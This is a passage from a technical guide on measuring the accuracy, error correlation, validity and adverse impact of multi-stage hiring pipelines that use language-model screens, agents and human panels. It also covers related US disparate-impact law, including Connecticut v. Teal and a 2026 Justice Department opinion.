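The fault cut the first three models' accuracy to about 20%. Giving the later stages access to the problem raised it to between 57% and 60%, still more than 20 points below the same pipeline without the fault. Llama solved so few problems in the strict pipeline that the fault did not detectably lower its accuracy.

Most of the recovery came from giving the problem statement to the stage directly after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, the pipeline kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy when no later stage received the problem statement, and 76% when only the next stage did. Including it there added about 60 tokens to a run of roughly 920. Replacing every word of it with a blank removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the content, not the length of the prompt.

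Adding an inspector agent helped only if it was given the original problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector had the problem than when it did not. With the two Qwen models, an inspector without the problem did not change the result on any item. With Phi-4 and Llama, it lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points when there was no fault to find. Giving each stage the full history of earlier outputs did not help either, because the history contained the fault.

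These figures probably overstate the damage in an ordinary pipeline, because Bu and colleagues inserted a serious fault every time and used small open models with reasoning mode switched off. They also noted that no widely used agent framework hides the original task so strictly by default. Their comparison with a single direct call is still worth copying, because even without a fault, the strict pipeline did worse than one call for three of the four models, by 13 to 32 points.

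The multiple-hurdle corrections can still describe a pipeline as it currently runs, because the logged scores include any influence of the screen's summary on the agent. They cannot predict the effect of a different screen. An employer can replace a written test and expect the interviewers to judge an applicant much as before, but an agent that reads a different summary may give the same applicant a different score. The organisation therefore has to rerun the later stages whenever it changes an earlier one, and an ablation that reuses the old scores would be misleading.

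It can also test recovery without waiting for outcomes. For example, it could change one important fact in each of 100 file summaries and count how often the agent finds the error. If the agent rarely does, giving it the original file is an easy remedy to try first.

### Stages that make the same mistakes

The retention rate in the running example was the product of the stages' selection rates, 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40. Multiplying them was correct because each rate was measured on the cases that reached that stage. If each rate is measured on all cases instead, multiplying them is correct only if the stages err independently.

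Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two checks wrongly pass a bad case, and let φ be the correlation between those errors among bad cases. Then

P(both pass) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a screen and an agent each pass 10% of bad applications when tested separately. If their errors were independent, 1% of bad applications would pass both. If their errors have a correlation of φ = 0.30, 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.09 = 3.7% pass both. In a pool with 8,000 bad applications, 296 get through instead of 80. The agent passes 37% of the bad applications that the screen missed, although it passes only 10% of bad applications overall.

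When errors are correlated, the two checks together also reject fewer good applications. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of the 2,000 good ones, again with a correlation of 0.30, then 1,674 pass both checks, compared with 1,620 if the errors were independent. Precision still falls from 95% to 85%, because the number of bad applications that pass rises by a larger proportion.

Language models do share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of each pair. By the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), ten judges with that correlation are equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

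Using more accurate models may not make their errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to go wrong on the same cases, so using them in sequence gained little.

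Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, worked out what happens with longer series of checks. His candidates are AI models awaiting release, but the calculation applies equally to applications that must pass every stage. Each candidate i gets a hidden score on test j,

S = √ρ θᵢ + √(1 − ρ) εᵢⱼ,

and passes if S exceeds a threshold. The factor θ is common to all the tests, ε is separate noise for each test, and both have a standard normal distribution. For a bad candidate, θ represents how well its flaws escape this kind of test. The parameter ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and the correlation φ between pass-or-fail results is smaller. For example, if half of the bad candidates pass each test, a ρ of 0.50 gives a φ of 0.33.

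Pollanen's main example has 1,000 bad candidates and 10 good ones. Each test passes 30% of the bad candidates and fails 5% of the good ones. The goal is for 99% of the candidates that pass every test to be good.

| Correlation ρ | Tests needed | Good candidates kept |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

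In the first row, the tests are independent, so on average 1,000 × 0.30⁸ = 0.07 bad candidates and 10 × 0.95⁸ = 6.6 good ones pass all eight. As the correlation rises, each extra test catches fewer of the remaining bad candidates but still rejects some good ones.

If the tests are independent, requiring only 15 passes out of 20 meets the target and keeps nearly all the good candidates. But with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between tests, even requiring all 20 gives a precision of only 86%. Guessing the correlation is risky. In another example, with 12 tests and 10 good candidates among 500, a team that assumes ρ = 0.2 expects a precision of 94% but gets 62% if ρ is really 0.4.

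These numbers come from a model with a single shared factor, so the exact values will not hold in a real pipeline. Pollanen also warns that one "effective number" of tests generally cannot describe both kinds of error. The figure of 3.5 independent judges in Hossain and colleagues' study is therefore useful for averaging judges' scores, not for requiring every judge's approval.

The correlation must be measured separately among good and bad cases. If two checks with independent errors each pass 90% of good cases and 10% of bad ones, and half the cases are good, their decisions correlate at 0.64 simply because both checks detect quality. Separating good cases from bad requires outcomes, including some for rejected cases, which random pass-through can also provide.

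The regressions used in personnel psychology still work when an agent and an earlier screen share errors, because they include the correlation between scores and don't assume that tests err independently. Organisations should stop multiplying error rates from separate tests, since that is only correct when the errors are independent. Giving the agent evidence that the screen did not see, such as official records, may reduce shared errors, but the organisation should check that it does.

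### Multiplying the validities of evaluation layers

Intermediate scores often come from a model acting as a judge, and the organisation may know how well the judge agrees with people but not how well it predicts outcomes. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a way to combine such partial evidence when evaluating agents:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

V₁ measures how well the test tasks represent the intended ability, V₂ how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ how well the judge agrees with an independent reference. If the three layers lose 30%, 20% and 25%, the bound is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

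Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and assumes that the layers fail independently. The product of V₁, V₂ and V₃ also has no clear interpretation as a correlation with an outcome, because the three terms measure different things. V₁ is one minus a distance between two distributions, V₂ is a correlation-type measure of agreement, and V₃ is a measure of agreement beyond chance.

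A product does hold in one special case. Suppose a judge's scores correlate 0.80 with human grades, and human grades correlate 0.50 with later performance. If the part of the judge's scores that human grades do not explain is unrelated to performance, the judge's validity is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. Without that assumption, it can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

which here is 0.40 ± 0.52, or −0.12 to 0.92. The judge could do better than the product by noticing something that the human graders missed. It could also do worse, for instance by rewarding a writing style that goes with poor performance. The product is therefore not a reliable upper bound, even when every number in it is a correlation.

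Multiplying validities makes even less sense for successive decision stages. In the earlier example, the two stages each had a validity of 0.40, and the best combination of their scores had a validity of 0.46. Multiplying would give 0.16, which wrongly implies that adding a second useful source of information makes prediction worse.

Caban could not calculate the full product for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. Most score answers with a fixed rule, so there is no second rater and V₃ is undefined. A fixed rule can be consistent and still wrong. In Caban's example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" always accepts the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." Some of the available inputs also match poorly. For one customer-service benchmark, V₁ comes from airline tasks and V₂ from retail tasks.

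His survey of published practice is more useful than the formula. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI systems, 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. He also cites a study that measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single model's agreement with people was 0.57, a panel of three models reached 0.43, and two people agreed with each other at 0.84.

The correction for unreliability, which rests on a derived formula, is the personnel method to keep. If a score's errors are random, its validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a judge with a reliability of 0.64 can have a validity of at most 0.80. But running the same model twice repeats its systematic errors, so high consistency between runs does not show that the judge is valid. Organisations should stop multiplying validities together and correlate the judge's scores with outcomes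 wherever they have them.

### Quick scores in place of slow outcomes

An organisation that waits a year for each outcome will want to know sooner whether a new prompt has improved its pipeline. A judge's score is available immediately, but even if it predicts which applicants will do well, it may be a bad guide to which changes to the pipeline will help. For example, a new prompt might raise the average score by giving more credit for confident writing, without improving the performance of the people hired.

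Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, borrows the concept of *trial-level surrogacy* from clinical trials to deal with this. Each past change counts as one trial with two true effects, τ_S on the quick score and τ_Y on the real outcome. The strength of the relationship across changes is

R² = cov(τ_S, τ_Y)² / (var(τ_S) × var(τ_Y)).

Schultzberg proves that this relationship can be absent even when the score fully accounts for the effect on the outcome within every trial, and perfect even when the score does not fully account for it.

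Past effects are estimates, and their noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's running example, the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates are 0.80 and 0.50, so a true R² of 0.60 appears as 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.24. He corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement variances from the variances of the estimated effects. He simulated histories of 200 changes in which the noise was as large as the real variation between changes. With a true R² of 0.50, the uncorrected estimates of R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones averaged 0.53, with a typical error of 0.17.

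Even when the relationship is strong, only some changes can be decided without an experiment. With an R² of 0.60 and a limit of 10% on the risk of approving a change that brings no benefit, 14% of changes qualify for immediate approval, 6% qualify for immediate rejection, and the other 80% still need an experiment. The estimated rule's error rate can also exceed the limit by chance. In simulated histories of 100 past changes with a limit of 5%, the error rate averaged 3.3% but exceeded 5% in a fifth of the histories.

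Schultzberg also tried the method on headline experiments from the media site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the estimated reliabilities were high (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks), but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to approve a change without an experiment, so it approved none. This is unsurprising, since clear headlines are not necessarily tempting, but it shows that a score can be measured precisely and still be a poor predictor of the outcome.

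Several other problems can make a quick score look better or worse than it is:

- **A judge may treat the new version differently.** In one example, a change truly raises the share of correct answers from 63% to 65%, but the judge recognises correct answers from the new version slightly less often (87% of the time instead of 90%). The judge then reports a fall of 0.25 points. A larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise.
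- **The history may already be selected.** If the organisation ran experiments only on changes that had passed an earlier check, the correction can subtract more noise than the remaining variation. In one case this turned a true R² of 0.60 into an apparent 1.
- **Different kinds of changes may not belong together.** Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes with an R² of zero in each and 0.81 when pooled.

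Approving changes by score also creates a new selective-labels problem, because nobody measures the effects of the approved changes. Schultzberg simulated a system in which changes with large score gains stopped improving the real outcome. The share of harmful approvals rose to 31%, above the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the experiments that still took place detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Running experiments on a random 40% of approved changes detected it in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods.

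Early ratings can still help fill in a person's missing later ratings, as in the multiple-hurdle methods. But an employer that revises its pipeline a few times a year will not have 100 comparable changes with known effects, so it cannot justify approving changes on a judge's score alone. It can use the score to discard obviously bad prompts and then randomly assign applicants to the remaining versions.

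### Stages that defer

The hurdle formulas assume that each stage either passes or rejects a case. An agent can also decline to decide and send the case to a person. This is useful when an application doesn't show whether the applicant has a given ability.

In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested this idea on answers to job-interview questions. The system judged each answer on three criteria. It advanced the applicant if it found positive evidence on all three, rejected the applicant if it found negative evidence on any, and deferred otherwise. A second rule required any supporting quotation to appear in the applicant's answer. Under a third rule, the system compared three differently worded versions of the same answer and deferred all three unless they led to the same decision. For comparison, a simpler system averaged scores from 1 to 4 and deferred when the average fell in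 the middle.

The table shows the results for 216 test answers. Disagreements are with reference decisions based on AI-assisted annotations.

| Method | Decided | Disagreements among decided cases | Deferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average score | 154 | 3 (1.9%) | 62 |
| Evidence rules | 200 | 9 (4.5%) | 16 |
| Evidence rules and quotation check | 195 | 8 (4.1%) | 21 |
| All three rules | 184 | 7 (3.8%) | 32 |

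The averaging system had the lowest disagreement rate but also deferred the most cases. The rates are not directly comparable because each one excludes the cases that method deferred, and a method can lower its apparent error rate by deferring difficult cases.

The wording check deferred 11 more answers, but 10 of them had agreed with the reference. All 10 came from sets in which two versions had led to "advance" and the third to "defer", so one uncertain result held back two apparently correct ones. At that rate, the check is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong decision is worth more than 11 human reviews, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The check had looked much better in an earlier batch of 216 answers, where 11 of the 26 extra answers it deferred had disagreed with the reference.

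In Alsayed's study, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers instead of real applicants. The same family of models produced most of the reference annotations, so shared errors could inflate agreement. The study shows how deferral rules change the number of decisions, but not whether they lead to better hires.

When an agent can defer cases to recruiters, the hurdle method needs a third category, "deferred", alongside "passed" and "rejected". Suppose the agent decides 1,700 of its 2,000 cases and passes 400, and recruiters pass 100 of the 300 it defers. The agent's selection rate is 23.5% and the recruiters' is 33%, but the stage as a whole passes 25%. Estimates of the stage's accuracy should cover all 2,000 cases. The log should record who made each decision, because outcomes could be missing at random for the cases the agent decided but not for those it deferred to recruiters, who may act on unrecorded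 information.

### Validation results that expire

Employers sometimes use the same test for years, but a model-based screen can change with each new release. Applicants can also change in response to the screen. *Performative prediction* is the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about.

The effect on validity depends on how applicants respond. If everyone learns to write applications that score half a standard deviation higher, the ranking and the validity stay the same, but a fixed cutoff that used to pass 20% of applicants will pass 37%. If only some applicants learn to do this, and which ones do is unrelated to their ability, it adds noise to the scores. Noise with half the variance of the original scores would lower a validity of 0.40 to 0.40 / √1.5 = 0.33.

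*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that repeatedly retraining a model on recent outcomes can fail to settle on a stable model when only accepted cases have outcomes. A stable model is one that remains the best choice for the population that results from its use. With complete outcomes, repeated retraining does reach a stable model, provided the population does not react too strongly.

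In the proof, every applicant would repay. A feature equals −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%, and the model may give this feature any weight from zero up to some maximum. If the lender could observe every outcome, the best weight would be zero. But if the current weight is above zero, the lender accepts only the +1 group. All of them repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises the weight to its maximum, and the model becomes more confident in rejecting the other 90%, even though the applicants have not changed.

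Valdrighi and colleagues train on the worst case within a plausible range of success probabilities for each rejected applicant. The range comes from accepted applicants with similar features. If those applicants succeed 60% of the time, and the probability of success can change by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between applicants, then a rejected applicant two units away has a probability between 0.30 and 0.90. The researchers prove that models retrained this way stay within a certain distance of the stable model, and that this distance shrinks as the ranges narrow.

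They tested the method in a simulated lending market based on real credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Lending decisions raised or lowered people's credit scores. The method performed nearly as well as a model with access to every outcome, and it ended closer to the stable model than the alternatives, which included retraining on accepted loans alone.

The weak point is the limit of 0.15, because a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot learn it from accepted cases. The true value was known in the main tests, and a further test estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. Halving the limit brought the results closer to the stable model in this simulation, but the true probabilities may then fall outside the assumed ranges, which would remove the guarantee. The main tests also assumed that people with the same features always have the same chance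 of repaying, which would be false if some applicants polished their files without improving their skills.

A validity study is still worth doing, but its result needs a date and a description of the model, prompt and applicants it covers. When only the model or prompt changes, the organisation can run the new version on stored files, because the recorded outcomes of last year's applicants stay the same whichever model scores them. In doing so, it should guard against the hindsight problem that affected DealsFlow.

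Stored files cannot show how next year's applicants will respond to the screen, so the organisation needs a small random pass-through sample every year. It can compare the new scores with the old ones straight away. A shift in the average or spread is an early warning that the old cutoff and validity may no longer apply, but only the new outcomes can show whether they do.

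## Measuring adverse impact at each stage

A stage can predict outcomes well and still reject one group of applicants far more often than another. An organisation can check for this as soon as the stage has run, because comparing pass rates requires only a record of each applicant's group and whether they passed, not their later outcomes.

The *adverse impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the screen passes 22.1% of applicants in group A and 18.6% of those in group B, the ratio for group B is 0.186 / 0.221 = 0.84. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination.

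A low ratio can also arise by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore also calculate

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)],

where s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p is the selection rate of the two groups together. They count a stage as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.80 and z is at least 1.96. With 4,000 applicants in group A and 6,000 in group B, the screen's z is 4.3. The difference is almost certainly real, but the screen still passes the four-fifths rule.

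The ratio depends on the cutoff as well as the scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A cutoff that passes 80% of group A gives a ratio of 0.88, one that passes 50% gives 0.76, and one that passes 20% gives 0.63. An organisation that tightens its screen can therefore expect the ratio to fall even if the model has not changed.

### Why a pipeline needs two sets of ratios

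Suppose the agent and the panel in the running example have the same ratio as the screen.

| Stage | Group A passing | Group B passing | Stage-specific ratio | Cumulative ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Applications | 4,000 | 6,000 | – | – |
| Language-model screen | 885 (22.1%) | 1,115 (18.6%) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Investigating agent | 243 (27.5%) | 257 (23.0%) | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Human panel | 106 (43.6%) | 94 (36.6%) | 0.84 | 0.59 |

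The stage-specific ratio compares the groups' selection rates among people who entered that stage, and the cumulative ratio compares them among everyone who applied. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole pipeline accepts 2.65% of group A and 1.57% of group B, a ratio of 0.59. If three stages had the same ratio, it would need to be about 0.93 for the cumulative ratio to reach 0.80.

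The cumulative ratio is not enough by itself either, because it doesn't show which stage caused the difference, and a later stage can offset a difference from an earlier one. De Corte and colleagues calculated both sets of ratios for the three-stage hiring process described earlier, which keeps 60%, 30% and then 10% of applicants. The applicants are 70% White, 20% Black and 10% Asian, and the ratios compare Black and Asian applicants separately with White applicants.

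| Stage | Black, this stage | Black, cumulative | Asian, this stage | Asian, cumulative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Cognitive and conscientiousness tests | 0.432 | 0.344 | 1.137 | 0.977 |
| Structured interview | 0.930 | 0.320 | 0.854 | 0.834 |

Most of the harm to Black applicants' chances comes from the tests. The questionnaire disadvantages Asian applicants but the tests favor them, so their cumulative ratio after the tests is 0.977, close to equality.

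Stage-specific ratios multiply to give the cumulative ratio only if every stage uses the same comparison group. Asian applicants had the highest pass rate on the tests, so measuring Black applicants against the highest group at that stage would give 0.432 / 1.137 = 0.38. An organisation should name its comparison group and keep it fixed when multiplying the ratios.

De Corte and colleagues' method predicts these ratios before anyone uses the pipeline. Its inputs are the correlations among the scores, the average difference between groups on each score and each group's share of the applicants. It calculates the cutoffs that would keep the intended number of people, then the proportion of each group that would clear all of them. It assumes that scores are jointly normal in every group, with the same variances and correlations but different averages. An organisation with complete logs can count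 who passed, but the method is useful for comparing designs the organisation has not tried.

### Differences in errors need outcomes

Equal pass rates do not guarantee that good applicants from each group have the same chance of being accepted, and neither do similar success rates among those accepted. Suppose 80 of the 106 people accepted from group A did well, as did 70 of the 94 from group B, giving success rates of 75% and 74%. The logs would be the same whether group B had 1,200 good applicants or 700. If group A had 800, the pipeline accepted 10% of them. If group B had 1,200, the same proportion of its applicants as in group A, the pipeline accepted under 6% of them, but if it had 700, the pipeline accepted 10%.

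Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that there can be no gap between groups among accepted cases even when there is one among all cases. For example, if the share of good applicants who were accepted is calculated only from accepted cases, it is 100% in each group because everyone counted was accepted. The gap is therefore always zero, whatever the gap among all applicants.

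Predicting the missing outcomes can also mislead. Suppose an organisation wants to compare the share of good applicants in each group, and fills in the rejected applicants' outcomes with a model's predictions. Let r be the share of a group that the pipeline rejects, and ε the average amount by which the model overstates those applicants' success. Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (r_A ε_A − r_B ε_B).

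Suppose 25% of group A and 15% of group B would do well. If the model overstates success by 5 percentage points among A's rejected applicants and 15 points among B's, the measured shares are both about 30%, and the true 10-point gap disappears. Because the pipeline rejects about 98% of applicants, nearly all of the model's error ends up in the measured gap.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays within a chosen limit if the measured gap and the term in brackets are each no larger than half that limit. They estimate the error on rejected cases by giving more weight to previously accepted cases that resemble them. Their learning algorithm encourages varied decisions so that more such cases exist. In partly simulated environments, it performed about as well and as fairly as a system with access to every outcome. But the method assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features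 and group membership, so a panel's unrecorded impressions could invalidate it.

Random pass-through avoids that assumption, but comparing groups takes far more outcomes than estimating one overall rate. If 8% of the rejected applicants in one group and 4% in the other would do well, the organisation would need to accept about 550 rejected applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

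### How earlier selection hides group differences

A stage can look fair because an earlier stage removed most of the people it would have treated differently. Applicants from a group that scores lower on the first screen have to be further above their own group's average to pass it. If the two stages' scores correlate, those applicants will also tend to score unusually high for their group on the second stage. This is range restriction again, but here it changes the group averages rather than the correlation with the outcome.

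Let d₂ be the difference between the groups' average scores on the second stage among all applicants, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the two stages' scores within each group. Let λ(a) again be the average of the top fraction a of a standard normal distribution. If the first stage passes fractions a_A and a_B of the groups, the difference on the second stage among those who pass is

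d₂ − r[λ(a_B) − λ(a_A)].

Suppose group B scores one standard deviation lower than group A on the first stage, which passes 30% of group A and 6.4% of group B. λ is then 1.16 for group A and 1.96 for group B, so the difference between the groups on the second stage falls by 0.80 × r. The table starts from a true difference of 0.50 and rescales the result by the slightly smaller spread of scores among those who pass.

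| Correlation between the two stages | Observed difference on the second stage |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |

Roth and colleagues simulated this problem in 2001, in work that De Corte and colleagues later extended. They found that observed ethnic group differences on a second test were 30% to 70% too small when the first test was selective, had large group differences of its own and correlated above 0.30 with the second. They warned researchers about comparing tests using differences measured at different points in a hiring process. A test that employers normally use late can look fairer than one they use early simply because earlier tests have already screened the applicants who take it.

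A stage's adverse impact ratio depends on which applicants reach that stage. In De Corte and colleagues' three-stage process, Black candidates' interview scores average 0.23 standard deviations below White candidates' among all applicants, but only 0.06 below among those who reach the interview. The interview's stage-specific ratio is therefore 0.93. If the employer interviewed everyone first and kept the same proportion, one in three, the ratio would be about 0.77 assuming normally distributed scores, and the interview would fail the four-fifths rule.

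Selection can also reverse or enlarge a difference. Black applicants start 0.09 standard deviations below White applicants on conscientiousness, but those who pass the combined cognitive and conscientiousness stage score 0.28 above White applicants who pass. Many of them needed a high conscientiousness score to make up for a lower cognitive score. Asian applicants' lead on the combined tests grows from 0.12 to 0.18 after the questionnaire.

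An organisation considering removing or loosening its screen should therefore not rely on the agent's current ratio. It could run the agent in shadow mode on a random sample of the cases the screen rejected, then compare the groups' scores across the whole pool.

### The order of the stages

De Corte and colleagues also asked whether the order of two equally valid stages affects who gets hired. They used the employer from the earlier cost comparison, which hires 200 of 1,000 applicants using a cognitive test and a structured interview. The applicants are 80% White and 20% Black, and the two scores correlate 0.24. Black applicants average 1.00 standard deviation lower than White applicants on the test and 0.23 lower on the interview.

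| First stage (share kept) | Second stage (share kept) | Mean outcome | Cumulative ratio, Black applicants | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test (45%) | Interview (45%) | 0.525 | 0.310 | $79,721 |
| Interview (45%) | Test (45%) | 0.528 | 0.265 | $115,653 |
| Test (50%) | Interview (40%) | 0.520 | 0.339 | $85,000 |

Putting the test first gives the higher ratio, even though the test has the larger group difference. De Corte and colleagues call this "rather unexpected". The formula for the hidden difference explains why it happens. Screening on the test first reduces the interview's group difference from 0.23 to about 0.06, so the interview then adds little adverse impact. Screening on the interview first reduces the test's difference only from 1.00 to about 0.96.

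The advantage holds when the employer applies the test no more strictly than the interview, but if the two scores do not correlate, it disappears when the stages are equally strict. De Corte and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a conscientiousness questionnaire as a third stage and when they changed the mix of applicants.

All three designs still have adverse impact ratios far below 0.80. Changing the order raises the ratio by 0.045, and relying slightly less on the test raises it by another 0.029. Doing most of the selection at stages with small group differences raises the ratio further, but it lowers the average performance of those hired when those stages predict performance poorly.

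### Fair stages do not always make a fair pipeline

Even exact equality at each stage may not carry over to the whole pipeline if the organisation tests the stages separately. In *Fair Pipelines* (2017), Bower and colleagues proved that a pipeline can violate *equal opportunity* even when each stage satisfies it. Equal opportunity here requires good applicants from each group to have nearly the same chance of passing. The paper also identifies conditions under which meeting this standard at each stage does guarantee it for the pipeline.

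Suppose an organisation tests two automated checks on all its applicants, and each passes half of the good applicants in both groups. In group A, the two checks pass the same people, so half of the good applicants get through both. In group B, the checks err independently, so only a quarter get through. Each check would look fair if audited separately, but good applicants in group B are half as likely as those in group A to pass both. Measuring the second check only on people who passed the first would reveal the problem, because the second check passes all the remaining good applicants from group A but only half of those from group B.

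This example also shows why the organisation has to test the models on its own applicants, in the order it uses them, even if a vendor has certified each one.

Requiring equal pass rates at every stage solves the multiplication problem but can exclude good applicants. In 2019, Emelianov and colleagues defined this loss, the *price of local fairness*, as the accuracy an organisation loses by requiring fairness at every stage instead of only at the end.

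In a small example, two groups have 100 applicants each, and the organisation wants ten from each. A quick first stage can pass 60 people to a thorough second stage that always identifies good applicants. In group A, the first stage can identify ten applicants who are certain to be good. In group B, 20 applicants are good, but the first stage can't distinguish them from the rest.

| Rule | Passed to second stage, A and B | Good applicants found, A and B | Good among the 20 accepted |
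|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal rates at the end only | 10 and 50 | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| Equal rates at both stages | 30 and 30 | 10 and 6 | 16 |

Advancing equal numbers from each group at the first stage uses 20 thorough reviews on people in group A whom the organisation does not need to see. The better design has a first-stage ratio of 0.20 against group A, yet both groups have the same final acceptance rate. Still, an applicant from group A who was rejected at the first stage might reasonably object that nobody looked at their file properly. Measuring accuracy cannot settle which ratio should matter, because that is partly a moral and legal question.

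### A vendor's screen at 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues studied these ratios in a working system. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Models from one company, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. A model then scored their play and either recommended them or did not.

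Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the White rate was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, which agrees with the company's own earlier analysis. But US guidelines apply to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues then tested the positions separately.

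| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for many tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. These shares are larger than the affected positions' share of all positions because the affected positions drew more applicants from those groups. Larger numbers of applicants also make a real difference easier to detect.

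Pooling pass rates across jobs can hide adverse impact when groups apply to the jobs in different proportions. Suppose 80% of applicants from both groups pass for one job, while 40% of group A and 28% of group B pass for another, a ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. If group A sends half of its applications to each job and group B sends 60% to the first, the pooled pass rates are 60.0% and 59.2%, a ratio of 0.99.

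The adverse impact appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove such differences from each model before use. The games include no questions about race and none of the names or activities that can reveal it on a résumé. Removing obvious signs of group membership from a screen's inputs evidently does not prevent adverse impact. A model that passed the vendor's test may also behave differently with the people who apply to a particular job.

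The data cover only the vendor's screening stage, where the models recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. Employers then decided whom to interview and hire. The study treats "not recommended" as a rejection, which is reasonable given an average of 2,404 applications per position, but employers used the recommendations in different ways. The figures therefore do not give the cumulative ratio for any employer's whole process.

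They also cannot show whether the models selected better workers, because Bommasani and colleagues did not measure validity. To train each model, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random people from its database as negative ones. A model trained this way learns to recognise people who play the games as current staff do, and those people would not necessarily perform well at the job.

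Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. If people who leave the question blank fare differently from others in their group, the measured ratios will be wrong, and the data give no way to check.

### Which stage US law examines

US law assesses particular hiring practices for adverse impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court read it to cover what lawyers call *disparate impact*, where a neutral requirement disproportionately excludes one group and is not related to the job.

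In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair final result does not excuse an unfair early stage. A state agency required employees seeking permanent supervisor positions to pass a written test before it considered them further. Among those who passed, it promoted Black candidates at a much higher rate than White candidates.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio, Black to White |
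|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed the test | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that its final promotions showed no discrimination against Black candidates. The Supreme Court rejected this defence five to four, because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had eliminated. An employer therefore cannot rely on its cumulative ratio to defend a screen that acts as a pass/fail barrier.

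The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, an employer should examine the individual components of a selection process if the total process for a job has adverse impact. If it does not, the agencies said they would usually take no action over individual components, but after *Teal* an employer can still be sued over a single stage.

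*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how a disparate-impact case now proceeds. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. For a pipeline, the first step requires separate ratios for each stage, and the second usually requires evidence of validity.

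### Federal enforcement in December 2026

The opinion, dated June 9, 2026, also concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that they hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so pressure them to make decisions based on race. The opinion would let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to the Justice Department, the opinion helps carry out Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate-impact liability.

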